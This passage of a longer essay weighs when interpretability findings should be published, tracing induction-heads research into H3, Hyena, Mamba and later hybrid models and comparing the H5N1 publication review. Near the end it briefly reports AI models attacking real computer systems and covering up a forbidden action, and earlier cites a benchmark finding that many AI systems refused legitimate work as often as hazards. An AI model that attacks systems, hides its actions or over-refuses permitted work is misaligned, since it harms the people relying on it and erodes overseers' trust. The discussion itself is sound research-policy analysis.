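| Release level | S(r) | C(r) | S(r) − C(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Trusted circle | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Public | 10 | unknown | 10 − C(public) |

Public release is the better choice only if its expected harm is below 5. Suppose the authors estimate a 10% chance that publication does harm of 80 and a 90% chance that it does none. The expected harm is then 8, so public release scores 2 and the trusted circle is better.

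Yet publishing will most likely do no harm, in which case it would have scored 10. Authors who follow the rule will therefore hold back many results that would have been harmless, nine out of every ten they withhold in this example. Their colleagues will usually think they are too cautious.

The choice depends heavily on the small probability of the worst outcome. If the possible harm is 80, the authors should publish when its probability is below 6.25%. They would therefore release the result to the public at an estimate of 5% but only to the circle at 10%, and few researchers could justify choosing one estimate over the other. If the possible harm is 800, the threshold falls to 0.625%. Probably no one can estimate C(r) this precisely, but authors can still use the rule to focus their effort on the worst plausible outcome and how likely it is.

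The trusted circle also carries some risk. Conjecture calculates that among ten people who are each 99% reliable, there is about a 10% chance that at least one leaks. If a leak does as much harm as publication, that adds 0.8 to the expected harm, close to the 1 in the table. A larger circle would add safety value but make leaks more likely. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post imagined a website where authors choose who may read each paper and readers sign a promise not to use it for capabilities work without permission, but could not quite picture it working.

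### What a delay can add

The example so far treats the decision as final, but authors who first share a result with a circle can still publish it later. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out that a lab can reverse a decision to withhold but cannot take back a release. Waiting is therefore more attractive when authors expect to learn something in the meantime.

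Suppose the circle can find out within six months whether the danger is real, and the delay reduces the value of publication from 10 to 9. If the result is harmless, the authors publish it and get 9. If it is dangerous, they keep it within the circle and get 6. After subtracting 1 for the risk of a leak, the expected score is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 − 1 = 7.7. This is higher than the score for publishing immediately (2) or for never sharing the result outside the circle (5).

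All of this benefit comes from what the circle learns. If its members only read the paper and keep quiet, the authors face the same choice six months later with the same uncertainty. Someone has to test the finding in larger models, or try to use it to improve capabilities and see how hard that is. This is itself capabilities research, so the circle needs members who can do it and can be trusted with a positive result.

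*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives another reason to share with some people first. In its mathematical model, an AI company decides when attackers and defenders each get a new AI system. If both get it at the same time, defenders must work harder just to keep up, but if defenders get it first, they gain a protective lead and attacks become less frequent. This reasoning applies better to findings that expose a weakness in a model's safeguards than to findings that make training cheaper. Early access to a cheaper training method can help safety researchers get more of their own work done, but it can't help them stop companies from adopting the method later.

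### Five questions for sorting a finding

Hobbhahn and Chan sort findings roughly by type of work. They consider basic insights into how networks function the riskiest, because these can change how developers design and train models. They think methods for detecting something inside a model, such as probes, carry less risk, and another example of a known kind of circuit carries very little. These types are a useful start, but a probe can also guide training, and a basic insight about a toy network may never affect a product. Five more specific questions help with the sorting.

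Sorting results depends partly on how directly a finding suggests a way to improve AI capabilities. A good test comes from the questionnaire that Wasil and colleagues wrote for AI labs, which asks researchers whether it would be easier for their own lab to build advanced AI if another group had released the work first. People who build models can often answer this better than interpretability researchers can.

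Reviewers can sort results by how much work remains before an engineer could use them. A ten-line code change might enter a company's next training run. An idea that needs another year of research gives safety researchers time to respond, and most such ideas fail along the way.

One way to sort results is by whether they hold in large models, since an effect found in a tiny network may disappear at scale. Outside researchers often cannot afford to check, and the companies that can are the ones most able to exploit a result that holds.

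Authors can withhold the sensitive part of a result when safety users don't need it. For example, an auditor may need a tool for reading a model's internal activity but not an observation that would make the model cheaper to run, so authors can publish the tool alone.

The value of withholding a finding depends partly on how close others are to it. If another group will publish the same finding in three months, withholding it prevents at most three months of harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which analyses the release of AI models whose parameters anyone can download, notes that two equally capable models can warrant different policies if users have different access to substitutes. Two equally powerful findings can warrant different policies for the same reason.

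The table applies these questions to three invented findings.

| | Bracket matching | Early warning of deception | Cheaper layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | How a small open model matches brackets in computer code | An internal signal, visible early in training, that a model is learning to deceive | A change to one layer, found while studying superposition, that halves the cost of training |
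| Suggests an improvement? | No | Indirectly: similar signals might show which training runs to abandon | Yes, directly |
| Work remaining | Years, if it is ever useful | Several months | Days |
| Holds in large models? | Unknown | Seen in medium-sized ones | Yes |
| Do safety users need the sensitive part? | Nothing is sensitive | Yes, the signal is the safety tool | No, they need only the account of superposition |
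| Are others close? | Probably | Two groups, perhaps a year away | No sign of it |
| Decision | Publish | Share with a circle, publish after six months | Withhold the change |

The early warning is worth delaying for six months but not withholding permanently, because every developer should eventually have it and two other groups will probably find it anyway. During that time, the circle can learn whether the warning works in large models and whether it helps engineers choose between training runs.

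The team that developed the more efficient layer would like to publish what it learned about superposition without revealing the design change. It can do this only if a good engineer could not work out the change from the explanation. Otherwise the team must withhold both, and safety researchers without access lose a result they could have used.

The questions do not settle every case. If a finding would transform both safety and capabilities, the safety users need the sensitive part, and nobody else is close to the same result, then S(public) and C(public) are both very large and the choice depends on which is larger. Lucius thinks alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, so he would expect the most important findings to be of this kind. If he is right, sorting gives little guidance on the few papers that matter most, though it works well for ordinary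 ones.

Sorting papers one at a time can also miss what they reveal together. Ten harmless descriptions of components might add up to an insight that an author would have withheld if it were all in one paper. A reviewer can guard against this by asking what a new paper adds to those already public, but only if the reviewer knows the earlier work well.

### Partial release in AI-and-biology papers

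Researchers who test whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon already publish only part of their work. In 2026, several of their papers reported full results but left out material that someone might misuse.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three laboratory-related tasks. The paper prints the prompts for two of them, designing DNA fragments and programming a liquid-handling robot. The third task was to get a DNA sequence past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, and the paper describes this task and reports the scores but omits the prompt. The team wrote that publication might draw attention to dangerous uses, but judged that the benefits of systematic testing outweighed the risk. Major AI companies already use the benchmark, so some of the people who most need the missing prompt can still run the test.

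*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) held back much more. Its 107 tasks measure whether AI agents refuse dangerous biological work without also refusing legitimate research. In 46 of them, the danger is hidden in an attached file or other data. Only two example tasks are public, and access to the full set is restricted. The paper still reports its main result, that many of the systems refused legitimate work at least as often as they refused the hidden hazards. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) similarly withholds the exact prompts used to probe five AI systems but describes how the systems' responses developed.

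These omissions work because the sensitive part is separate from the conclusion. A policymaker can act on a refusal rate without seeing the prompts. In many interpretability findings, the conclusion is itself the sensitive part. If a paper reports that a model performs just as well without a certain component, an engineer could test that without the paper's code.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem with one of the biology papers, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave people with little biological experience access to several language models and compared them with people who could use only the internet. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The team left out operational details, but a would-be attacker could still learn from the result that language models help. The researchers published it because they thought hiding it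 would leave the people who design safeguards unaware of a fast-changing risk. In effect, they judged S(public) to be larger than C(public), although they quantified neither.

Omitting material makes a paper harder to check. Without a test's prompts, outside researchers cannot repeat it or see whether a badly worded prompt caused a surprising score. But publishing everything does not guarantee that anyone will check it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reported a pilot study of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. This is weak evidence, since the sample is small and a new paper would rarely have a replication to cite.

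### Few published procedures, and fewer criteria

Staged release is already policy at Apollo Research, which does interpretability research and tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. Under its director, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo adopted differential publishing (Apollo Research, 2023), which sorts projects into secret, private and public, much as Conjecture did. Every new project starts as secret, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to make the case. The director decides by default, after consulting the person who proposed the project, and Apollo may widen access in small steps. Apollo also committed to actively trying to publish whatever it considers safe.

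Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) confirms that the policy is still in force and adds that staff redact sensitive information from publications. While recruiting, Apollo also told applicants that it was not yet publicly discussing a new approach to mechanistic interpretability because the information might be hazardous.

Keeping results secret at first suits Apollo partly because it tests dangerous capabilities and handles other companies' confidential information. The same default would create a lot of paperwork and little protection for a group that mostly describes components of small open models.

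Apollo's policy covers all its research and specifies who decides and who may see a project, but it gives no detailed test for when an interpretability result is dangerous. Conjecture's examples are more specific but cover only faster training. Anthropic considers releases case by case and formally reviews difficult ones, but has declined to discuss in detail what it regards as safe to publish. No organisation appears to have published a review procedure specifically for interpretability papers, with criteria that an outside author could apply.

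Navaie proposes a code for all AI safety research, with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for settling disputes about hazardous information. An audit of eight alignment papers suggested that people can apply the code's scoring rubric fairly consistently, but the audit did not test whether they would recognise a result that speeds up capabilities.

Wasil and colleagues recommend that labs complete the group's questionnaire before major releases and that lab leaders, and perhaps a review board, read the answers. In one exercise, staff imagine that the release led to a catastrophe and explain how it might have happened. If the explanation is plausible, they should consider other ways to release the work. Wasil and colleagues warn that a questionnaire can give false reassurance, especially if researchers fill it in after they have decided to publish.

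They also suggest "responsive release", a way to decide when a delay should end. Researchers write up a sensitive finding, timestamp it, and store it in an encrypted private archive with a short statement of why they withheld it. They publish it when another team publishes something sufficiently similar, or may publish it after a set period if nobody does. Robert Hooke similarly announced his law of springs as an anagram in the seventeenth century, which established that he had it first without revealing it.

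This would reduce the fear of losing credit, which is a strong pressure to publish, although the two teams would probably still share the citations. It would also end secrecy at about the point where it stops protecting anything. But the trigger could fail for interpretability, because a company that rediscovers a way to make training cheaper may use it for years without publishing. The original paper would then stay in the archive, unavailable to safety researchers. Wasil and colleagues would let authors appeal for early release if the benefit to safety outweighs the risk, but this requires the judgement about S(r) and C(r) that the trigger was meant to avoid.

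## Has published interpretability work made AI more capable?

The best-documented case of capability spillover from interpretability starts with induction heads and leads, through several new designs, to language models that companies released in 2026. The papers along the way cite one another, but a citation alone doesn't show whether engineers got the idea for a design from interpretability, got a task for testing designs, or only cited the work. The forum posts that popularized this case say that interpretability "inspired" the later work, which could mean any of these.

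### Induction heads gave engineers a target

An induction head completes repeated patterns, so after A B … A, it predicts B. Olsson and colleagues studied these heads for safety reasons, hoping that understanding a model's internal structures could help developers deal with its problems more systematically. The heads form just as models get better at using earlier text, and when the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the improvement shifted too. Some heads also made looser matches, and could help translate a sentence by matching words with similar meanings across the two languages.

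This suggested to engineers that much of transformers' ability to use context comes from a simple operation: looking up what followed a token the last time it appeared. A rival design that couldn't do this would probably be a poor language model.

Engineers wanted a rival because attention is expensive. It compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it as each token arrives:

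xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at step i, xᵢ is the state and yᵢ is the output. The matrix A controls what is kept from the old state, B controls how the new input enters the state, and C and D control what the layer outputs. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but the state has to hold everything the model will use later.

### H3 used recall tasks to find what was missing

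State-space models did well on audio but poorly on language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022). In the induction task, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then one of the letters, and must give the number paired with that letter (2 for "a").

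Two existing state-space layers, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on the first task and made many mistakes on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these layers lacked two abilities: remembering what came just after a particular event, and comparing tokens from different parts of a text. Their new layer, H3, supplies both. Its output is

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where Q, K and V are three re-expressions of the input, the two SSMs are state-space layers, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. In the example, when the model reads "2", the shift layer still holds the previous token, "a". The first multiplication uses this to let "2" into memory under the key "a", and the diagonal layer keeps it there. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication lets the stored "2" out.

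Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
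| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 alone nearly matched the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat it by one point of perplexity. The largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a large mixed dataset, compared with 5.7 for an existing transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

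Fu and colleagues write that Olsson's interpretability paper inspired their tasks, and they justify the tasks by its claim that such skills account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from context. The mechanism described in that paper may also have helped them design H3. In an appendix, they follow Olsson and colleagues in sketching how two attention layers can solve the recall task, and they say that the first layer approximates the shift matrix used in H3. H3 therefore uses state-space layers to do roughly what a pair of attention heads does, although Fu and colleagues do not say that they arrived at the design this way.

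H3 also drew on other work. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, written six years before the induction heads paper. They describe the H3 layer as loosely inspired by linear attention, an older approximation of attention that uses less compute.

The hybrid results are another reason to give interpretability less credit. The older Gated State Spaces layer almost completely failed the induction task, but a model that combined it with two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.8, which was 0.8 points better than the transformer. The H3 hybrid was 1.0 points better. Most of the H3 hybrid's improvement therefore came from mixing two kinds of layer, which engineers had already tried, and only 0.2 points came from using H3, the layer that passed the recall tests.

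### Hyena and Mamba kept the tests and changed the design

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) credit interpretability more explicitly in *Hyena Hierarchy*, which introduces the next design. They describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They used the tasks to identify three useful properties of attention: how it mixes tokens depends on the text, it can reach back any distance, and it needs no extra parameters for longer texts. They then built a layer, Hyena, with all three. It replaces H3's state-space parts with long convolutions, which combine each token with all earlier ones using weights that depend on distance. A small network generates those weights.

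Poli and colleagues also cite Olsson's paper as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do, which was one of their reasons for thinking that a substitute needing less compute might exist. Interpretability therefore supplied part of the motivation for Hyena as well as the tests. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes a stronger statement, that Hyena "would not have been possible without" such research. The acknowledgements in the April 2023 draft of the Hyena paper do not contain that sentence, though the body of the paper gives similar credit.

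At 355 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer with about 20% less training computation. This saving didn't fully translate into speed, because Hyena used the chips less efficiently. It ran faster than ordinary attention only on texts longer than about 2,000 tokens, and faster than the best attention software only somewhere above 4,000. At 64,000 tokens it was 100 times as fast.

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) kept the induction task but rejected part of the earlier explanation. H3 and Hyena use multiplication to make the layer respond to the text. Gu and Dao argued that this cannot help a model ignore irrelevant tokens between two relevant ones, because the model still updates its state by the same rule for every token. In Mamba, the current token alters that rule by changing the matrices B and C and the size of each update. The model can then ignore a filler word or clear its memory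 when a new document begins.

Gu and Dao tested this on selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens and ignore the randomly spaced ones between them. H3 scored 57.0% and Hyena 30.1%. Putting their selective layer inside the H3 design raised its score to 99.7%. On the induction task, Mamba was trained on strings of 256 tokens and still had perfect accuracy on strings of about a million. No other design they tested worked on strings more than twice its training length.

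Mamba also did better on a set of standard tests, averaging 63.3% at 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 59.1% for Pythia, a transformer of the same size, and 58.0% for the largest H3 hybrid. It generated text about five times as fast as a similar transformer.

Gu and Dao write that they built on intuition from two tasks, selective copying and induction heads. Only the induction heads task comes from interpretability. They also prove that the gates of older recurrent networks are a special case of their selection mechanism. Such gates date back to at least 1997, so a researcher who had never heard of induction heads could have reached the same idea through them.

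The recall tests, a simple task borrowed from interpretability, had helped engineers find a weakness, but they were too easy and led the engineers to think they had fixed it. *Zoology* (2023), from the Stanford group behind H3, compared 17 language models and found that a 70-million-parameter attention model recalled earlier text better than a 1.4-billion-parameter model that combined gates with convolutions. This surprised the researchers, because gated-convolution models could solve the artificial recall tests perfectly. They designed a harder test in which the model must look up several things in one text, and showed that adding a little attention where the input required it closed 97.4% of the gap.

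### The 2023 forecast was right about H3 and wrong about hybrids

In 2023, Wache thought that H3 and Hyena would probably not shorten AI timelines much and that "this type of architecture" was unlikely to become the state of the art. Lawrence Chan replied that no paper crediting interpretability had led to a real capability advance, and certainly not to one that lasted as models grew. Chan cited the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that general methods with more computation tend to beat designs that build in human insight.

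Their scepticism about the two named designs has held up, since the main hybrid models of 2026 use other layers. But the broader type of architecture is now common. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two NVIDIA models that combine Mamba layers with attention. The larger one has 120 billion parameters and solves 51.78% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test. Its predecessor, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), processed up to 2.2 times as much text per second as OpenAI's open model of similar size and was more accurate on many tasks, though it also used other techniques to save computation.

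Alibaba's Qwen team gives a more controlled comparison in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). It trained three 25-billion-parameter models on the same 480 billion tokens. The ordinary transformer averaged 49.87% on nine benchmarks. A hybrid that used a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers averaged 53.81%. The third model replaced those recurrent layers with attention limited to the nearest 128 tokens. It averaged 51.15%, achieving about a third of the hybrid's improvement without any recurrent layers.

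Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the designs of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models are hybrids. But the forecast about this type of architecture was wrong for open models.

It is much less clear how much research on induction heads contributed to these models. Like H3, Gated DeltaNet stores values under keys, but for each token it looks up the value already stored under that token's key and writes only the difference between that value and the new one. It also lets old entries fade. In its account of the layer, the Qwen team traces it to a 2021 paper on "fast-weight" memory and cites no interpretability research. There is an indirect link, because Gated DeltaNet was introduced in 2024 as an improvement on Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba.

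The parts closest to the induction-heads research have also done less well in some tests. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares designs at about one billion parameters on mathematics, code and question answering, where lower scores are better. Mixing Gated DeltaNet with attention improved on the transformer in all three areas, lowering the mathematics score from 0.622 to 0.604. Mixing Mamba-2 with attention in the same proportion did worse than the transformer in all three. Engineers are still changing the recurrent layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with a version that forgets more selectively raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

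*The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) cites Olsson's paper and a 2025 mechanistic interpretability workshop paper on retrieval. The citations show that the authors knew of this research, but they are very weak evidence that it improved their models.

### Gated attention: an explanation that came after the improvement

A second case concerns attention sinks. Many language models direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. A common explanation is that each head's attention must add up to 100%, so it has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. A reader of this research might guess that giving heads a way to contribute nothing would improve the model.

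In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) improved a 15-billion-parameter model by adding a gate after the attention calculation. The gate multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. Perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, and the score on a general knowledge test rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. A simpler gate, with one number per head, added only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.792, while adding 400 million parameters elsewhere in the network lowered it only to 5.964.

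The gate also made training more stable, which allowed settings at which the ordinary model failed to train. The average share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the gated models performed better on texts longer than those they had trained on.

The researchers found the better design by measuring performance, then looked inside the model to help explain why it worked. They had noticed that an earlier gated design kept most of its advantage when they removed the component that was supposed to explain it. They then compared more than 30 variants, with gates in five positions, and chose the one that performed best.

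The explanation may still help engineers choose their next experiment, because it suggests that a gate works best when it is often nearly closed and when each head has its own. But if we count gated attention as a spillover from interpretability, we should count only what the explanation adds to later designs, and nobody has measured that.

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* lists many more attempts to use internal measurements to guide training, edit small parts of a model or reduce the cost of running it. This is deliberate capabilities research, but a better score in a paper does not show that developers adopted the method in a leading model.

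### Most improvements came from trial and error

The recent architecture papers show engineers making progress in the usual way, by testing changes and measuring the results. The Qwen team judged every proposed change by its effect on test scores, on the cost of training and running the model, and on the stability of training. Some results would have been hard to predict from theory. For example, removing word-order information from the attention layers made little difference early in training, but later it made the model much more likely to keep generating text without stopping. The Olmo researchers similarly compared models with one, three and seven recurrent layers for every attention layer.

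The new Qwen model beat a predecessor with three times as many parameters on eight of fourteen benchmarks and came close on the rest, while using about a ninth as much training computation. The team attributes this to a combination of changes, including to the architecture and training method, and doesn't present any of them as a result of interpretability.

Some interpretability research is also of little use to engineers. As Stephen Casper pointed out, techniques that force a network to be readable often make it perform worse. In the H3 case, though, researchers studied an ordinary, successful network, and others applied the findings to one that needs less compute. The poor performance of readable networks is therefore weak evidence about the risk from research on how the best models work.

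### Would the same advances have come anyway?

A citation can show that one paper influenced another, but the earlier paper sped up progress only if the advance came sooner than it otherwise would have. If Olsson's paper brought hybrid models forward by three months, its effect on AI progress is limited to three extra months of using them, however good they are. If another group was about to reach the same design, the effect is close to zero.

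Something like these hybrids would probably have arrived anyway. Researchers were already working on state-space models because attention took so much compute. Associative recall and gates were years old, and engineers had already combined state-space layers with attention. A team that wanted to know why its models were worse than transformers could well have tried a recall test without reading about induction heads. Neither test requires looking inside a network, only checking its answers.

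Olsson's paper gave engineers a reason to choose those tests over many others. All the ingredients already existed, but nobody had combined them in this way until H3, which appeared less than ten months after the paper. The timing is consistent with the paper having made H3 appear sooner, but also with the Stanford group having already been working toward it.

Counting citations could also give too low or too high an estimate of spillover. An engineer at an AI company who uses a published interpretability method to fix a failing training run has little reason to announce it, and people often forget where an idea came from. The most important cases may be inside companies. Academic authors, on the other hand, sometimes cite well-known work mainly to make their own seem important.

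Better evidence would come from a team that recorded, before it knew the result, why it tried a design, or from a comparison between engineers who had an interpretability finding and engineers who did not. None of the cases here includes either kind of evidence.

### How strong the cases are

The table grades each case by how likely it is that interpretability contributed to the design.

| Case | What interpretability supplied | Measured gain | Strength of the link |
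|---|---|---|---|
| H3 (2022) | One test task, the reason for using it, and possibly part of the mechanism | Perplexity 3 points better than the best older state-space layer, but only 0.2 better in a hybrid | Strong |
| Hyena (2023) | Test tasks and part of the motivation | About 20% less training computation at a small scale | Strong |
| Mamba (2023) | One of two motivating tasks | Matched transformers twice its size | Moderate |
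| Mamba hybrids (2026) | An inheritance through Mamba | Up to 2.2 times the throughput of a similar model, with other changes | Weak to moderate |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrids (2026) | A remote inheritance through Mamba-2 | About 4 percentage points on nine benchmarks | Weak |
| Gated attention (2025) | Mostly an explanation afterwards | Perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 | Weak |

The link between interpretability work and these designs weakens as the designs become more useful. Someone arguing that interpretability is dangerous can cite Olsson's influence on H3 and the success of hybrids in 2026, but has to assume that the influence survived four years of redesign by people with other sources of ideas. On this evidence, published interpretability work has probably helped some capabilities research a little, but no one has shown that it made a major advance happen sooner.

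This is only mildly reassuring because, as Chan noted in the same reply, few proposed improvements last, so we learn little from each failure, while one success could have a very large effect. A commenter who was asked which changes to network structure had lasted, apart from attention, named skip connections (which let information bypass a layer), better ways of encoding word order, and a method for keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Nearly every large language model uses these. An interpretability finding that led to one more change of that kind would outweigh all the cases in the table.

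In 2023 there was also little evidence that interpretability had improved safety. One critic in the discussion complained that far more papers used interpretability to improve capabilities than to improve alignment, and could name only one new alignment method that had come from it, a form of steering. Another commenter named a second steering method, which had reportedly come from research on a network trained to play Othello. If interpretability had rarely changed anything, we should expect its effect on capabilities to have been small, and we can't infer much from that about what a more successful field would do.

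### The field now aims at different results

The research that identified induction heads tried to explain how transformers work in general. Two of the largest teams have since moved away from that goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Anthropic's followed a year later. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the Anthropic team once focused mainly on fully explaining networks by breaking them into parts, but now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic research on how models think and generalise.

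Part of the reason is that developers can learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants to catch misaligned thinking by examining the model's internal activity. The team also investigates why models have misbehaved, including in incidents where Claude attacked real computer systems.

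A finding about why one model covered up a forbidden action is less likely to suggest a new architecture than a general account of attention is, so this kind of work should produce fewer spillovers like H3. But the team also wants to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes and predict how training will change a model. A tool that can do this for deception might also help an engineer work out why a model is bad at mathematics and which training data would fix it. If so, future spillovers are more likely to appear in how companies train their models than in published architectures, and outsiders would find them harder to detect.

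## The H5N1 papers: how a review board decided and then reversed itself

No outside board appears to have ruled on whether to publish an interpretability paper, so anyone setting up such a board has to learn from other fields. The best-documented case is the NSABB's review of two papers on H5N1 bird flu. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out important details. Three months later it recommended publishing both papers, though a third of its voting members opposed publishing one of them.

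### What the two groups had shown

H5N1 was spreading among birds and occasionally infected people who handled them. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. Scientists disagreed about the true death rate because people with mild infections rarely go to hospital and so are not counted. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so.

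The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two groups that studied whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, led the other. Each group produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people because their respiratory systems are similar. Kawaoka's group worked with less virulent strains. The results did not prove that either virus would spread among people, but they showed that H5N1 could adapt in this way and might therefore cause a pandemic.

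Fouchier does not seem to have broken any rules. In an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the Dutch biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen said that Fouchier's laboratory had raised its safety level for the project and met Dutch and American requirements. Fouchier had also sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Van der Bruggen thought the case exposed a difference few people had considered before, between securing a virus and securing information about it.

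Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

### December 2011: publish the conclusion, leave out the details

Accounts differ on how the papers reached the NSABB. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who served on the board, writes in *H5N1* (2014) that the White House's national security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board for advice. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, writes that the editors of *Science* sent Fouchier's paper to the NIH, which passed it on. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, says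 that the two journals requested the review. All of these parties may have played some part, but in every account the board became involved only after the experiments were finished.

Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority to stop or change either paper and could only make recommendations. In *Restricted Science*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) count only one earlier ruling, in 2005, when the board quickly supported publishing research that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus. Two former members, Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), suspect in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that the board did not know what a problematic paper would look like until it saw these two.

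The board's members spent hundreds of hours discussing the papers in private. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 then voted to redact them. They wanted the journals to publish the general conclusion, which would warn governments that H5N1 might cause a pandemic, but to leave out methods and other details that could help someone recreate the viruses. Researchers and health officials who needed the details would get them separately. The members mainly feared terrorism, but also that full publication would prompt more laboratories to take up the work, which would make an accidental release more likely.

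The authors and journals agreed, although they had no obligation to. *Science* set one condition, that the US government write a transparent plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked for them as part of their work.

### The moratorium and the Geneva meeting

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop certain experiments for 60 days. According to Epstein, the pause covered research that could make highly pathogenic H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, as well as experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. The researchers defended their work as safe and important, but said they wanted to allow time for public debate. They later extended the pause, which lasted about a year. The pause prevented new results of this kind but did not settle what to do with the two papers.

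The debate was bitter. Ron Atlas, a biologist who had helped write an influential 2004 report on dual-use research, told Holtcamp that a meeting in New York was as hostile as any he could recall.

In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought researchers and health officials to Geneva. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified several points about their experiments. Twenty-two participants from 11 countries then called for full publication, arguing that the findings would help health authorities watch for dangerous strains. The authors revised their papers, and a few days after the meeting the US government asked the NSABB to review them again.

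### Two votes in March 2012

The board met on 29 and 30 March. Members read the revised papers, questioned the authors, and heard from flu experts, health officials, journal editors and security specialists. The agenda included a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes what members considered and why they disagreed.

The board supported publishing research without restriction unless someone could directly misuse it to create "a significant and near-term risk" to public health and safety, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. All 18 voting members recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper, after some scientific corrections. The majority warned that the paper should not include any further information that would help someone make a virus both highly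 pathogenic and able to spread through the air.

| Question about Fouchier's paper | The 12 in favour | The 6 against |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse it soon? | Apparently not | Yes, immediately and directly |
| Was the virus both airborne and highly pathogenic? | Apparently not | Apparently yes |
| Would it help disease surveillance? | It might, and could also guide vaccine planning | Perhaps, but not soon, and it might distract from more important natural mutations |
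| Would withholding it do harm? | Yes, it could damage international cooperation on flu | Cooperation was essential, but most of the benefit was not near |

The two sides disagreed about both what the virus could do and how much risk to accept. Members had read the same manuscript and questioned the same author, but 12 thought the airborne virus had probably lost much of its ability to cause disease, and six thought it had not.

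### What had changed since December

The revised paper gave a less alarming account of Fouchier's virus. In CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), the editor of *Science*, Bruce Alberts, explained that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died, and that the virus killed ferrets only when researchers put extremely high doses into their windpipes. Anyone who had heard about Fouchier's Malta talk could have expected something much worse. *Science* had also given Fouchier more space to explain how the work might benefit public health.

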